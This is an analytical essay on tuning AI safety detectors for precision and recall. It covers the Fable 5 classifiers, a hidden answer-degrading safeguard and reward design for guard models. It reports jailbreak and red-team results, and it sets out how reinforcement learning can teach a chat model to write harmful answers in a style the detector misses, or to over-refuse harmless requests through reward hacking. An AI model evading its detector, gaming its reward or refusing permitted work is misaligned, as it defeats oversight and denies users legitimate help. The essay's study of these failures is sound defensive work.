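An operator can favour recall by lowering the detector's threshold or by widening the definition of a positive. Anthropic mostly did the second when it chose to block nearly all biology. Under that definition, flagging "What is protein?" was correct, although it would be a false alarm for a detector meant to catch requests for help with a biological weapon. Precision measured against the wider definition could therefore have been high even if nearly every flagged user had asked something harmless.

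### What the breadth bought

The best evidence of high recall at launch comes from cybersecurity. The detectors flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work by then. Nobody in that test tried to disguise the task.

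Attackers found Fable 5 much harder to jailbreak than earlier models. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could spend 400 turns on a short task and backtrack whenever a detector stopped it. The attacker completed 73% of tasks against Claude Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. In a public contest that used similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each limited to one of the simpler tasks.

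The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive security. After about two more days, they had extended it to some multi-step tasks, though they could not reliably complete long ones. The contest entrants had faced limits that real attackers might not, since they could not automate their attempts through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Recall-first tuning greatly increased the effort an attacker needs, but it did not stop skilled testers.

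Anthropic's launch announcement has no comparable results for the biology detectors. These were the broadest detectors, and the ones whose burden on harmless users Anthropic defended most directly.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fullest explanation of why it blocks requests that it believes are harmless. Requests that fall between the clearly safe and the ambiguous are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this range the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

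A low threshold helps catch harmful requests that look innocent, as well as weak jailbreaks. In an invented example, a dangerous request scores 0.9 when worded plainly and 0.6 when disguised. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 misses the disguised request. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches it, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7. The stronger the disguises an operator expects, the lower the threshold has to be, so a detector built for determined attackers can have a far higher false-positive rate than one built for careless ones.

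A margin also means that an attacker who gets slightly past the detector reaches only material the operator blocked out of caution. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which release one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which release a whole class of them.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 on 12 June was minor. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but others can check its claim about what public models can do.

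The episode points to a side effect of wide margins. When an operator blocks harmless material, anyone who gets around the block has technically jailbroken the system, and outsiders can't easily tell whether what leaked was harmless or dangerous. A wider margin can therefore lead to more reported jailbreaks even as it makes each one less harmful. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would grade a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. Operators could use the scale to decide which misses to fix first.

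The government's reaction led Anthropic to shift the detector further towards recall. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It said the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. By Anthropic's own account, the gap that the classifier closed had exposed nothing dangerous.

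### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of safeguard, which targeted requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing training pipelines and chips. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal protections. According to the original system card passage, which Willison reproduced, users would not see this safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its help less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

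The plan drew immediate criticism. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics would unknowingly measure a weakened model. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, described the visible filters as quite sensitive and frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and named the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

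Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said it had first chosen an invisible safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let it ship quickly "with very few false positives".

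The reasoning is sound, within limits. Suppose a visible detector has 95% recall and attempts are independent. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average and knows at once which one succeeded. If the detector is hidden, the same 20 attempts yield 20 answers, about 19 of them degraded, and nothing marks the good one. If the question is about training a large model, identifying the good answer might take an expensive experiment. The operator can then accept a narrower target or a smaller safety margin without making the attacker better off.

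Operators can therefore adjust secrecy as well as precision and recall. Hiding a detector can reduce false alarms without helping attackers, but it makes each remaining false alarm much worse. A user who sees a fallback can reword the request, switch tools or complain, while a user who unknowingly receives a degraded answer may build on it for weeks. Secret degradation also creates doubt among users the detector never flagged, because anyone doing related work who gets a poor answer has to wonder why. Lambert calls a model that loses intelligence without notice "categorically misaligned".

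Hiding a detector also prevents the user complaints that would reveal its mistakes. Fable 5 stopped rerouting "What is protein?" within days of a user noticing it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found a similar mistake in the hidden safeguard, or checked the claim that it had very few false positives. The 0.03% estimate counts all affected traffic, whether or not the safeguard was right to act, so it is little evidence of accuracy.

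The safeguard's visibility doesn't seem to have ruined its precision. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* lists frontier model development, biology and distillation as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't give the rates, so even these could be high.

The same page describes a different defence against probing. In those three categories, Anthropic charges for requests that its detectors block before the model has written anything, with the stated aim of disrupting coordinated attacks. An attacker probing a visible detector therefore pays for each blocked attempt. An honest user whose request is wrongly blocked also pays, but knows that it was blocked.

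### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an 85% cut in biology fallbacks. To make the cut, its staff rewrote what the company calls the classifier's constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

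The change was meant to help people who ask about laboratory results, symptoms or school biology, and to let Fable 5 do more for doctors and nurses. A smaller safety margin remained, so some very low-risk questions still trigger a fallback. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked as dual-use subjects, and flagged requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and referred people doing that work to its vetted-access programmes.

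Anthropic did not publish recall before and after the change. It reported that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research biology, which could mean 99% recall or 85%. As an invented example, suppose that before the update the detector sent 1,000 biology requests to the weaker model, including all 100 that were harmful or dual-use. Both outcomes below fit an 85% fall.

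| | Before | After, good outcome | After, poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful or dual-use | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Harmless | 900 | 52 | 90 |
| Precision | 10% | 65% | 40% |
| Recall | 100% | 98% | 60% |

In the good outcome the detector has learned to tell the two groups apart, while in the poor one it has become far more permissive and precision still rises fourfold. Someone who saw only the number of fallbacks, or even only the precision, would think both updates had gone well.

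Recall on plainly worded requests would not show the full effect of a smaller safety margin either, because the margin exists largely to catch disguised requests. A fair test would include attacks that testers had adapted to the new classifier. Publishing an overall recall percentage would reveal very little to attackers, though Anthropic might fear that it would help them. Sharma and colleagues published one for the chemical-weapons detectors in 2025.

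The August announcement applies the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, applies it to how often the detectors fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks were on such harmless requests, which would mean the detectors had very low precision on biology at launch.

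### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change. Fable 5 had blocked searches for vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for them in source code, which defenders usually have. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Allowing a whole class of requests reduces fallbacks even if the detector is no better at sorting the rest.

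This time Anthropic also published a measure of recall. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the detectors flag, and Fable 5.1 scores at the top of the scale. That is good evidence against a large loss of recall on examples of this kind. However, a test can't show small differences between strong detectors once scores reach the maximum, and disguised attacks need separate testing. Testing by Anthropic and outside organisations had found no jailbreak of critical severity.

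Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in the detectors while it worked on accuracy, because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 did. It kept the biology safeguards inherited from Fable 5 after the August update.

The current model keeps this arrangement. According to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Keeping the fallback models fixed makes sense for safety, because their abilities limit what a flagged user can get. But users lose more from a false alarm each time the main model improves. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5, so on that measure a scientist lost nothing by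 being sent to Opus 5. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. The test covers more than biology, and the settings may differ between the two reports, but with a gap that wide, a false-positive rate that users could accept in August may be much harder to accept now.

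## How do unequal penalties in training move a detector towards precision or recall?

Anthropic adjusted the detectors around Fable by changing how readily they fire and by redefining what they look for. A developer can also set the balance between precision and recall during training, by penalizing missed jailbreaks and false alarms unequally. The proportion of harmful examples in the training data has a similar effect, so it can shift the balance unintentionally.

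### From rewards to a threshold

Suppose training rewards a detector for each verdict, and the reward depends on the outcome. Call the reward r_TP for a catch, r_FN for a miss, r_FP for a false alarm and r_TN for correctly passing a harmless exchange. Comparing the average rewards for flagging and passing, in the same way that the expected-cost rule compares average costs, shows that the detector earns most by flagging an exchange when its probability of harm p satisfies

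p > (r_TN − r_FP) / ((r_TN − r_FP) + (r_TP − r_FN))

When training uses rewards, the penalty for each kind of error is the gap between the reward for a right verdict and the reward for a wrong one. A reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong has the same best policy as a reward of +1 and −1, because in both cases the gap is the same for jailbreaks as for benign inputs, so the threshold is 1/2.

The clearest published test of an unequal reward is in malware detection, not jailbreak detection. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained detectors for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They ran 1,000 ransomware programs and 1,000 harmless ones in an isolated Windows environment and recorded 103 features of each program's behaviour, such as how many files it deleted or renamed. They trained the detectors by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions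 and adjusts to the rewards that follow. A detector's verdict on one program did not affect which program came next, so each verdict was a separate decision and the formula applies to it directly.

| Reward | Right verdict | Miss | False alarm | Gap on ransomware | Gap on harmless programs | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Uneven | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1/3 |

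Ferdous and colleagues describe the uneven reward as 4:1, because a miss scores −2 and a false alarm scores −0.5. But a detector that makes a mistake also loses the +1 it would have earned. Their later calculation includes this loss and gives 2:1, which is the ratio that sets the threshold. For a true 4:1 ratio with the other rewards unchanged, a miss would have to score −5, and the threshold would be 1/5.

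With one learning algorithm and one random seed, the uneven reward cut misses from 14 to 8 of the 1,000 ransomware programs, a fall of 43%. False alarms rose from 7 to 9 of the 1,000 harmless programs. The paper's abstract gives the 43% as an average over all configurations, but the pooled figures for four algorithms show misses falling from 3.0% to 2.2%, or by about 26%. Misses fell on average for every algorithm, so the finding that the uneven reward reduces them is well supported. Its effect on false alarms is less certain. With a different seed, the same algorithm and settings produced five fewer misses and 11 more false alarms.

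The test set was also half ransomware. If one program in 10,000 were ransomware, the 43% improvement would mean 0.6 more catches and about 2,000 more false alarms per million programs, or more than 3,000 false alarms per extra catch. The detector's training reward treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, but someone with that preference would reject this trade.

### The training mix as a hidden penalty

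The mismatch arises because a detector learns how likely harm is in its training data rather than in the traffic it will meet. If training penalizes misses and false alarms equally and half the examples are harmful, the detector learns to flag an exchange when harm is more likely than not in that data. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same rule flags any exchange with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which would make sense only if a miss were about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

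In general,

effective penalty ratio = reward ratio × (odds of harm in training / odds of harm in traffic)

The table applies this to traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000.

| Reward ratio, miss to false alarm | Harmful share of training data | Effective ratio in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.01% | 1:1 |
| 1:1 | 7.18% | about 770:1 |
| 1:1 | 50% | about 10,000:1 |
| 2:1 | 50% | about 20,000:1 |
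| 1:1 | 75% | about 30,000:1 |

The training mix affects the effective ratio far more here than the reward does. Doubling the penalty for a miss doubles the ratio, while raising the share of harmful examples from 7% to 50% multiplies it by 13. An effective ratio of 10,000:1 may suit a detector for weapons instructions, but a developer who balanced the data only to give the detector enough harmful examples did not choose that ratio. Like Elkan's correction for raw scores, the formula assumes that the harmful and harmless exchanges in training resemble those in use.

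*TWGuard* reports a small empirical test. Researchers at Chunghwa Telecom trained a guard model for Taiwanese users on data in which 7.18% of the prompts were harmful, roughly the share in a well-known collection of real chatbot conversations. They also trained versions on balanced data, and tested all the models on 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

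| Training data | Prompts | Harmful share | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 16,267 | 7.18% | 8 | 1 | 94.0% | 0.2% |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Balanced, without machine-written prompts | 1,078 | 49.6% | 3 | 9 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The errors moved in the direction the formula predicts, although a handful of prompts account for the whole difference. The sizes of the first two training sets imply that both contain about 1,170 harmful prompts, so the balanced set differs mainly in lacking some 14,000 harmless ones. The version trained with natural proportions had higher precision at most levels of recall, so the extra harmless prompts improved its ranking of prompts as well as shifting the threshold.

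The two balanced versions rank prompts about equally well but sit at different points on nearly the same curve. They differ by a set of machine-written prompts, which were harmful variations on harmless questions. Training on examples so close to the boundary between harmful and harmless seems to have made the guard less likely to flag prompts, even though the share of harmful examples stayed at about half.

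### Rewards in guard models

Several teams have trained guard models with reinforcement learning, usually to make them reason in writing before giving a verdict. The common method, group-relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same input, scores each one, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Four published reward functions for this kind of training give a complete miss and a false alarm the same score, but the resulting guards balance precision and recall quite differently.

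Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, gave their guard one reward for laying out its reasoning in the required format and another for the right verdict. A wrong verdict forfeits the same amount whichever kind of error it is, so the best threshold is 1/2. They report accuracy and F1, and neither figure shows how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. Together, though, the two figures reveal the share of all examples that the guard caught:

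catches = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

A reward that penalizes misses and false alarms equally has no built-in preference for precision or recall, and the errors it corrects depend on the errors the guard makes. On XSTestResponse, a set of model answers, reinforcement learning with this reward cut the guard's errors from 23.1% of examples to 3.0%, while the share of examples it correctly flagged stayed close to 7%. Nearly all the errors removed must therefore have been false alarms. On BeaverTails, another set of model answers, errors fell from 30.7% to 18.6% and the share correctly flagged rose from 39% to 46%, so misses fell by about seven percentage points and false alarms by about five.

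Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained *GuardReasoner-VL*, a guard for text and images, with a reward split equally between its verdicts on the prompt and on the answer. A wrong verdict scores worse after brief reasoning than after longer reasoning, up to a limit, but misses and false alarms count equally at any given length of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' training data was less neutral than their even reward. To make the examples harder, they joined pairs of them and labelled the result harmful if either part was. If half the original examples were harmful and the pairing were random, three quarters of the joined ones would be harmful. The even reward would then act like penalising misses three times as heavily as false alarms on balanced data. Favouring recall makes sense for a guard that has to find harm buried in harmless text, but the published F1 scores, which combine precision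 and recall, don't show how far this guard favours it. One of the benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on it.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, measured both kinds of error as they changed the training. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, attaches a written warning to a risky request and leaves the decision to the protected model. They began with supervised training, in which the guard learns to imitate labelled examples. As they added examples, accuracy rose on harmful inputs and fell on harmless ones, while the average changed little. They describe the result as over-cautious. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the guard a reward of 1 if a language model judged its label and explanation correct and 0 if not.

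| Training | Accuracy on harmful inputs | Accuracy on harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 97.8% | 69.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new harmless dataset | 96.0% | 75.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with seven new harmless datasets | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 86.0% | 95.1% |

The reward was even throughout, and the data moved the balance. Errors on harmless inputs fell from 31% to 5%, while errors on harmful inputs rose from 2% to 14%. Part of this is a plain trade of recall for precision. The guard also became better at telling the two groups apart, since the gap between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate widened from 67 to 81 percentage points. (An answer with the right label but a contradictory explanation counts as an error here, so these figures slightly overstate misses and false alarms.)

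The harmless datasets had to be new to the guard. When Huang and colleagues used harmless examples like those from the supervised stage, the guard earned a nearly perfect reward in training but did worse on harmless test inputs. The group-relative method helps explain this. If every sampled answer to an input is right, none scores above the average, so the guard learns nothing from that input. Even a very heavy penalty for false alarms would have no effect on harmless examples where the guard never raises one.

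A reward can also favor precision or recall without doing so explicitly. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that checks the record of an AI agent's actions against an operator's policy of up to 100 rules and lists the rules that the agent broke. An exact answer scores +1. Accusing an agent that broke no rule scores −0.5, as does clearing an agent that broke one. If the guard is sure which rule is at stake, both errors score 1.5 points less than the exact answer.

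The gaps on violating and clean records stop being equal when the guard is uncertain which rule was broken. Suppose the guard gives equal probability to two rules that the agent might have broken. Its best answer is to list both, which earns partial credit of 0.33 if there was a violation. The gap on violating records is then 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83, while the gap on clean records is still 1.5. The best threshold rises to 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.83), or about 64%, so the reward favours precision whenever the rule is in doubt.

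The largest AdaGuard model favoured precision on the team's own test set, raising 16 false alarms on 500 clean records and missing 89 of 500 violating ones. On DynaBench, a benchmark from another team, its precision was 77% and its recall 75%, so it barely favoured precision there. Feng and colleagues did not test the reward separately from the rest of the training, so the training data may account for as much of the result as the reward does.

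### When an unequal reward cancels out

An unequal penalty could have no effect at all in some versions of group-relative training. Any one input is either harmful or harmless, so all the wrong verdicts on it are errors of the same kind. Take the uneven ransomware rewards and suppose that half the sampled verdicts on each input are right:

- On a harmful input, the rewards are +1 and −2. The average is −0.5, so the answers score 1.5 above or below it.
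- On a harmless input, the rewards are +1 and −0.5. The average is 0.25, so the answers score 0.75 above or below it.

Training then adjusts the guard twice as strongly on the harmful input, which is the purpose of the 2:1 ratio. But the methods for AdaGuard and GuardReasoner-VL also divide each score by the group's standard deviation, which is 1.5 in the harmful case and 0.75 in the harmless one. This gives both inputs scores of +1 and −1, which removes the extra penalty for misses.

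RSafe and GuardAdvisor subtract the average reward without dividing, so an unequal reward would still have an effect. With the method that also divides, a developer who wants more recall has to use more harmful examples or give them more weight. This did not hurt AdaGuard or GuardReasoner-VL, whose rewards were not meant to favour one error over the other. But a developer who added a heavier penalty for misses to the same recipe could see no change and wrongly conclude that penalties don't matter.

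### Penalties on single tokens

One high-scoring token is enough to stop a streamed answer, so a harmless answer gets through only if all of its tokens, often hundreds, score low. If errors on different tokens were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 800-token answers would require a per-token rate of about one in 800,000. The usual training loss averages errors over all tokens, so a single bad score barely affects it.

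*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses a softmax-weighted loss, which weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score, so the highest-scoring tokens dominate. In an invented example, a harmless answer has 799 tokens with a log-odds score of −5 (a probability of harm below 1%) and one token with a score of +5 (above 99%). The ordinary average loss is 0.013, so training would treat the answer as a success, even though the detector would have cut it off in use. With softmax weights, the one bad token carries about 96% of the weight and the loss is 4.8, about 370 times as high.

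An ordinary loss penalises low scores on the opening sentences of an answer that turns dangerous later, which encourages the detector to predict harm before any evidence of it appears. With softmax weights, the opening has little effect on the loss once a later passage scores high. The detector then needs a high score somewhere in a harmful answer and low scores everywhere in a harmless one, which matches the rule the operator applies in use. This asymmetry does not commit the detector to precision or recall, because the operator still chooses the threshold.

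### Verdicts that are hard to retune

If a detector gives graded scores, an operator who dislikes the balance of precision and recall set in training can move the threshold. Guard models that reason before answering often leave little room for this. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without written reasoning. The score was the probability the model assigned to "Unsafe" as its verdict.

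| Setting | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default verdict | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| Reasoning, 5% budget | 5% | 46.0% |
| Reasoning, 3% budget | 3% | 32.2% |
| Reasoning, 1% budget | 1% | 13.8% |
| No reasoning, 1% budget | 1% | 40.0% |

Reasoning generally improved accuracy across the models in the study, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. But it also pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of wrong verdicts. Lowering the false-positive rate from 15.3% to 1% means removing about 14 of every 15 false alarms. If raising the threshold removed correct detections at the same rate, recall would fall to about 5%. Measured recall was 13.8%, which is higher than that but only about a third of what the same model achieved without reasoning.

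Chegini and colleagues traced the problem by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Averaged over many false alarms, the probability climbed steadily towards certainty. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so once it has written several sentences about why a request looks dangerous, "Unsafe" is almost bound to follow. The final score then reflects how well the verdict fits the reasoning, and any real uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model happened to take.

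Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone probably makes the scores even more extreme. Suppose an exchange has a 60% chance of being harmful, and the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A guard that always flags it earns 0.60 on average, while one that flags it 60% of the time earns 0.52. The reward therefore favours certainty even when it isn't justified. The usual supervised loss, by contrast, is lowest when the guard's stated probability is 60%.

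*ResponseGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss in a reasoning guard, which kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Developers may therefore have little room to change the balance between precision and recall after training such a guard.

Chegini and colleagues tried several ways to recover a usable score:

- **Asking the model for its confidence.** With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen Team, a stated confidence from 0 to 100 gave an average recall of 15.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly worse than the 16.8% from the word's probability. On several datasets it caught nothing, because the model used too few different values.
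- **Setting a standard of certainty in the instructions.** Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall on ToxicChat at the same false-positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1%. The reasoning versions still generally trailed the ones that answered directly.
- **Averaging the scores with and without reasoning.** The researchers tested this on hallucination detection, which means spotting answers that their source documents don't support. On questions about Covid-19, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average.

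The Covid-19 result also shows that reasoning doesn't always hurt at a low false-positive rate. The reasoning model's default false-positive rate on that dataset was 2.4%, so the threshold had few false positives left to remove. Averaging takes little more compute than reasoning alone, since a direct verdict needs one short extra pass, but Chegini and colleagues did not report results for it on jailbreaks or other harmful text.

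### Changing the reward or moving the threshold

For a detector with graded scores, changing the reward can have the same effect as moving the threshold. The best ransomware detector estimates the reward of each verdict, and the difference between the two estimates is a score. If the estimates are exact, that score is 4p − 2 with the even reward and 4.5p − 1.5 with the uneven one. The detector flags a program when the score is above zero, so p must be above 1/2 with the even reward and above 1/3 with the uneven one. Lowering the even detector's cutoff from 0 to −0.67 would then make it flag the same programs as the uneven detector, with no retraining. Ferdous and colleagues compared the two rewards at each detector's default cutoff, so their results don't show that the uneven reward did better than a lower cutoff would have.

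When a detector learns probabilities from labelled examples, counting each harmful example twice in training doubles the odds of harm it assigns. This has the same effect on the verdicts as keeping the original detector and halving the odds at which it flags.

This equivalence holds only if the detector ranks exchanges in the same order either way, and real training can change the order. A heavier penalty on misses makes a small model use more of its limited capacity on the harmful examples that are difficult for it. New data can change the order too, as the extra harmless prompts did for TWGuard. Penalties also can't make up for a poor ranking. Ferdous and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with misses weighted five times as heavily as false alarms, and the best of them still missed 2.5% of the ransomware. Their best reinforcement-learning detector, with an effective ratio of 2:1, missed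 0.8% and raised fewer false alarms than that classifier.

If the scores are fine-grained enough, a threshold can also weight the two kinds of error much more unequally than a reward can, for example 100,000 to 1 for weapons instructions. Ferdous and colleagues kept their ratio small partly because very large rewards can destabilise training. The most extreme ratio they cite, from network security, is 10:1.

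For most detectors with graded scores, it makes sense to train on plenty of realistic harmless traffic and use the threshold to set the final balance between precision and recall. An operator can change a threshold within minutes, set it differently for each category of harm, and reverse the change if complaints rise. Retraining takes longer, and the new detector may fail on exchanges that the old one handled well, so the operator has to measure both error rates again.

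The balance between precision and recall has to be set during training for a reasoning guard with saturated scores, because the training data and reward largely decide how many harmless exchanges it will block. Operators who adopt such a guard from another company should first measure its false-positive rate on their own traffic, since there may be no setting that lowers the rate later without losing most of the recall.

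## What happens to a model trained on a detector's verdicts?

Developers can also use a detector's verdicts as the reward when training a chat model. The training works much as it does for guard models, except that the detector scores the chat model's answers. An error by a detector that only filters affects one exchange, but an error in the reward changes how the model answers in later conversations, including those that no detector checks.

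### How a detector's errors become habits

The simplest reward gives an answer 1 if the detector passes it and 0 if the detector flags it. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it nearly always gets 1. A helpful answer to a harmless question gets 1 − F on average, where F is the detector's false-positive rate on answers of that kind. Refusing therefore gets a higher average reward than helping whenever F is above zero, and the same reward when F is zero.

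A developer can add a reward bonus for helpfulness. If the bonus is h, a flag subtracts c, and the detector flags a fraction F of helpful answers, then helping earns h − cF on average and refusing earns 0. Refusing therefore scores higher once F exceeds h / c, which is 5% with an invented bonus of 0.5 and a penalty of 10. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of exam-style chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. A chat model trained with those error rates and these weights would keep answering the exam-style questions and learn to refuse the graduate-level ones, whereas the same detector used as a filter would let 74% of the graduate-level questions through. Training on a detector that wrongly flags some questions about a subject can therefore produce a model that refuses nearly all of them.

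The model can avoid refusing if it finds a helpful answer that the detector accepts. A detector that reacts to certain technical terms may teach the model to leave those terms out. Training favours refusal most when the model can't predict which wordings the detector will accept.

Misses reward harmful answers, and training makes those answers more common. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use the standard solution to this problem to explain why a mistaken reward does so much damage:

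new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training resists change. Because the reward sits in an exponent, a modest mistaken reward can make a rare answer common. In an invented example with β = 0.2, a flag costs 5 points and complying with the request earns a helpfulness bonus of 1. The chat model gives three kinds of answer to a dangerous prompt:

| Answer | Share before training | Reward | Share after training |
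|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 0 | 75% |
| Harmful, in a style the detector catches | 9.8% | −4 | about 0% |
| Harmful, in a style the detector misses | 0.2% | +1 | 25% |

The detector caught 98% of the harmful answers before training but catches almost none afterwards, because the model has stopped writing the kind it can catch. Recall measured on the original model's answers is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector will work as a reward. Training may take a while to find the style of harmful answer that the detector misses, but with eight sampled answers per prompt, that style would turn up for about 16 prompts in 1,000.

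### A reward that pays for refusing

A reward with badly chosen numbers can teach over-refusal even if its information about the prompt is accurate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a reward on purpose in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Their models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, receive an image and a question and either answer or refuse. The reward called R1 uses a label for the prompt's risk level and searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

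| Prompt label | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −3 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The model never sees the label, so it has to decide from the prompt alone. If it assigns probability q to a prompt being risky rather than harmless, the expected reward is 3q − 1.5(1 − q) = 4.5q − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5q for answering. Refusing has the higher expected reward when q is above 1/3, the same threshold that the reward-to-threshold formula gives for detectors. A model following R1 would therefore refuse a prompt to which it assigned a 60% chance of being harmless.

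Under R1, refusing always earns a higher reward than answering on prompts labelled ambiguous. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward even for a prompt with a 10% chance of being risky, 40% of being harmless and 50% of being ambiguous, since 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.75 = +0.15. This conflicts with the example answers that Yao and colleagues prepared for ambiguous prompts, which answer the question and add a short safety note.

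R1 also subtracts 0.01 points per word, which favors refusals because they are short. An answer 140 words longer than a refusal loses an extra 1.4 points, which lowers the break-even probability from 33% to 18%. A model can reduce this penalty by writing shorter answers, but then a reward meant to control safety also removes detail from harmless answers.

The revised reward, R2, scores refusing an ambiguous prompt slightly lower than answering it (−0.2 against +0.5). It also halves the weight of the scores for refusing and answering, and gives up to 3 extra points for using the words of a reference answer. An answer that uses a quarter of those words earns 1.5 points.

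After training, a much larger model judged whether each answer was reward hacking. Yao and colleagues' label is broader than over-refusal, because it covers overcautious, generic or irrelevant answers as well as needless and formulaic refusals. It excludes justified refusals. The table gives the reward-hacking rate on 320 clearly risky or clearly harmless test prompts.

| Model size (parameters) | Hacking rate with R1 | Hacking rate with R2 |
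|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

R2 did better at every size. Its main difference from R1 is that it rewards content, while R1 gives full marks to any reply to a harmless prompt that avoids the refusal phrases, even an irrelevant one. The probability at which refusing and answering score equally is 36% under R2 and 33% under R1, a difference probably too small to explain the improvement.

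The results with ambiguous prompts also suggest that the bonus for refusing them was only part of the problem. When Yao and colleagues added such prompts to the training and test data, the smallest model's hacking rate rose by 5.5 points with R1 and by 5.1 points with R2, even though R2 removed the bonus. They blame the design of the rewards rather than the difficulty of the data, but the similar rises under two different rewards suggest that difficulty played some part.

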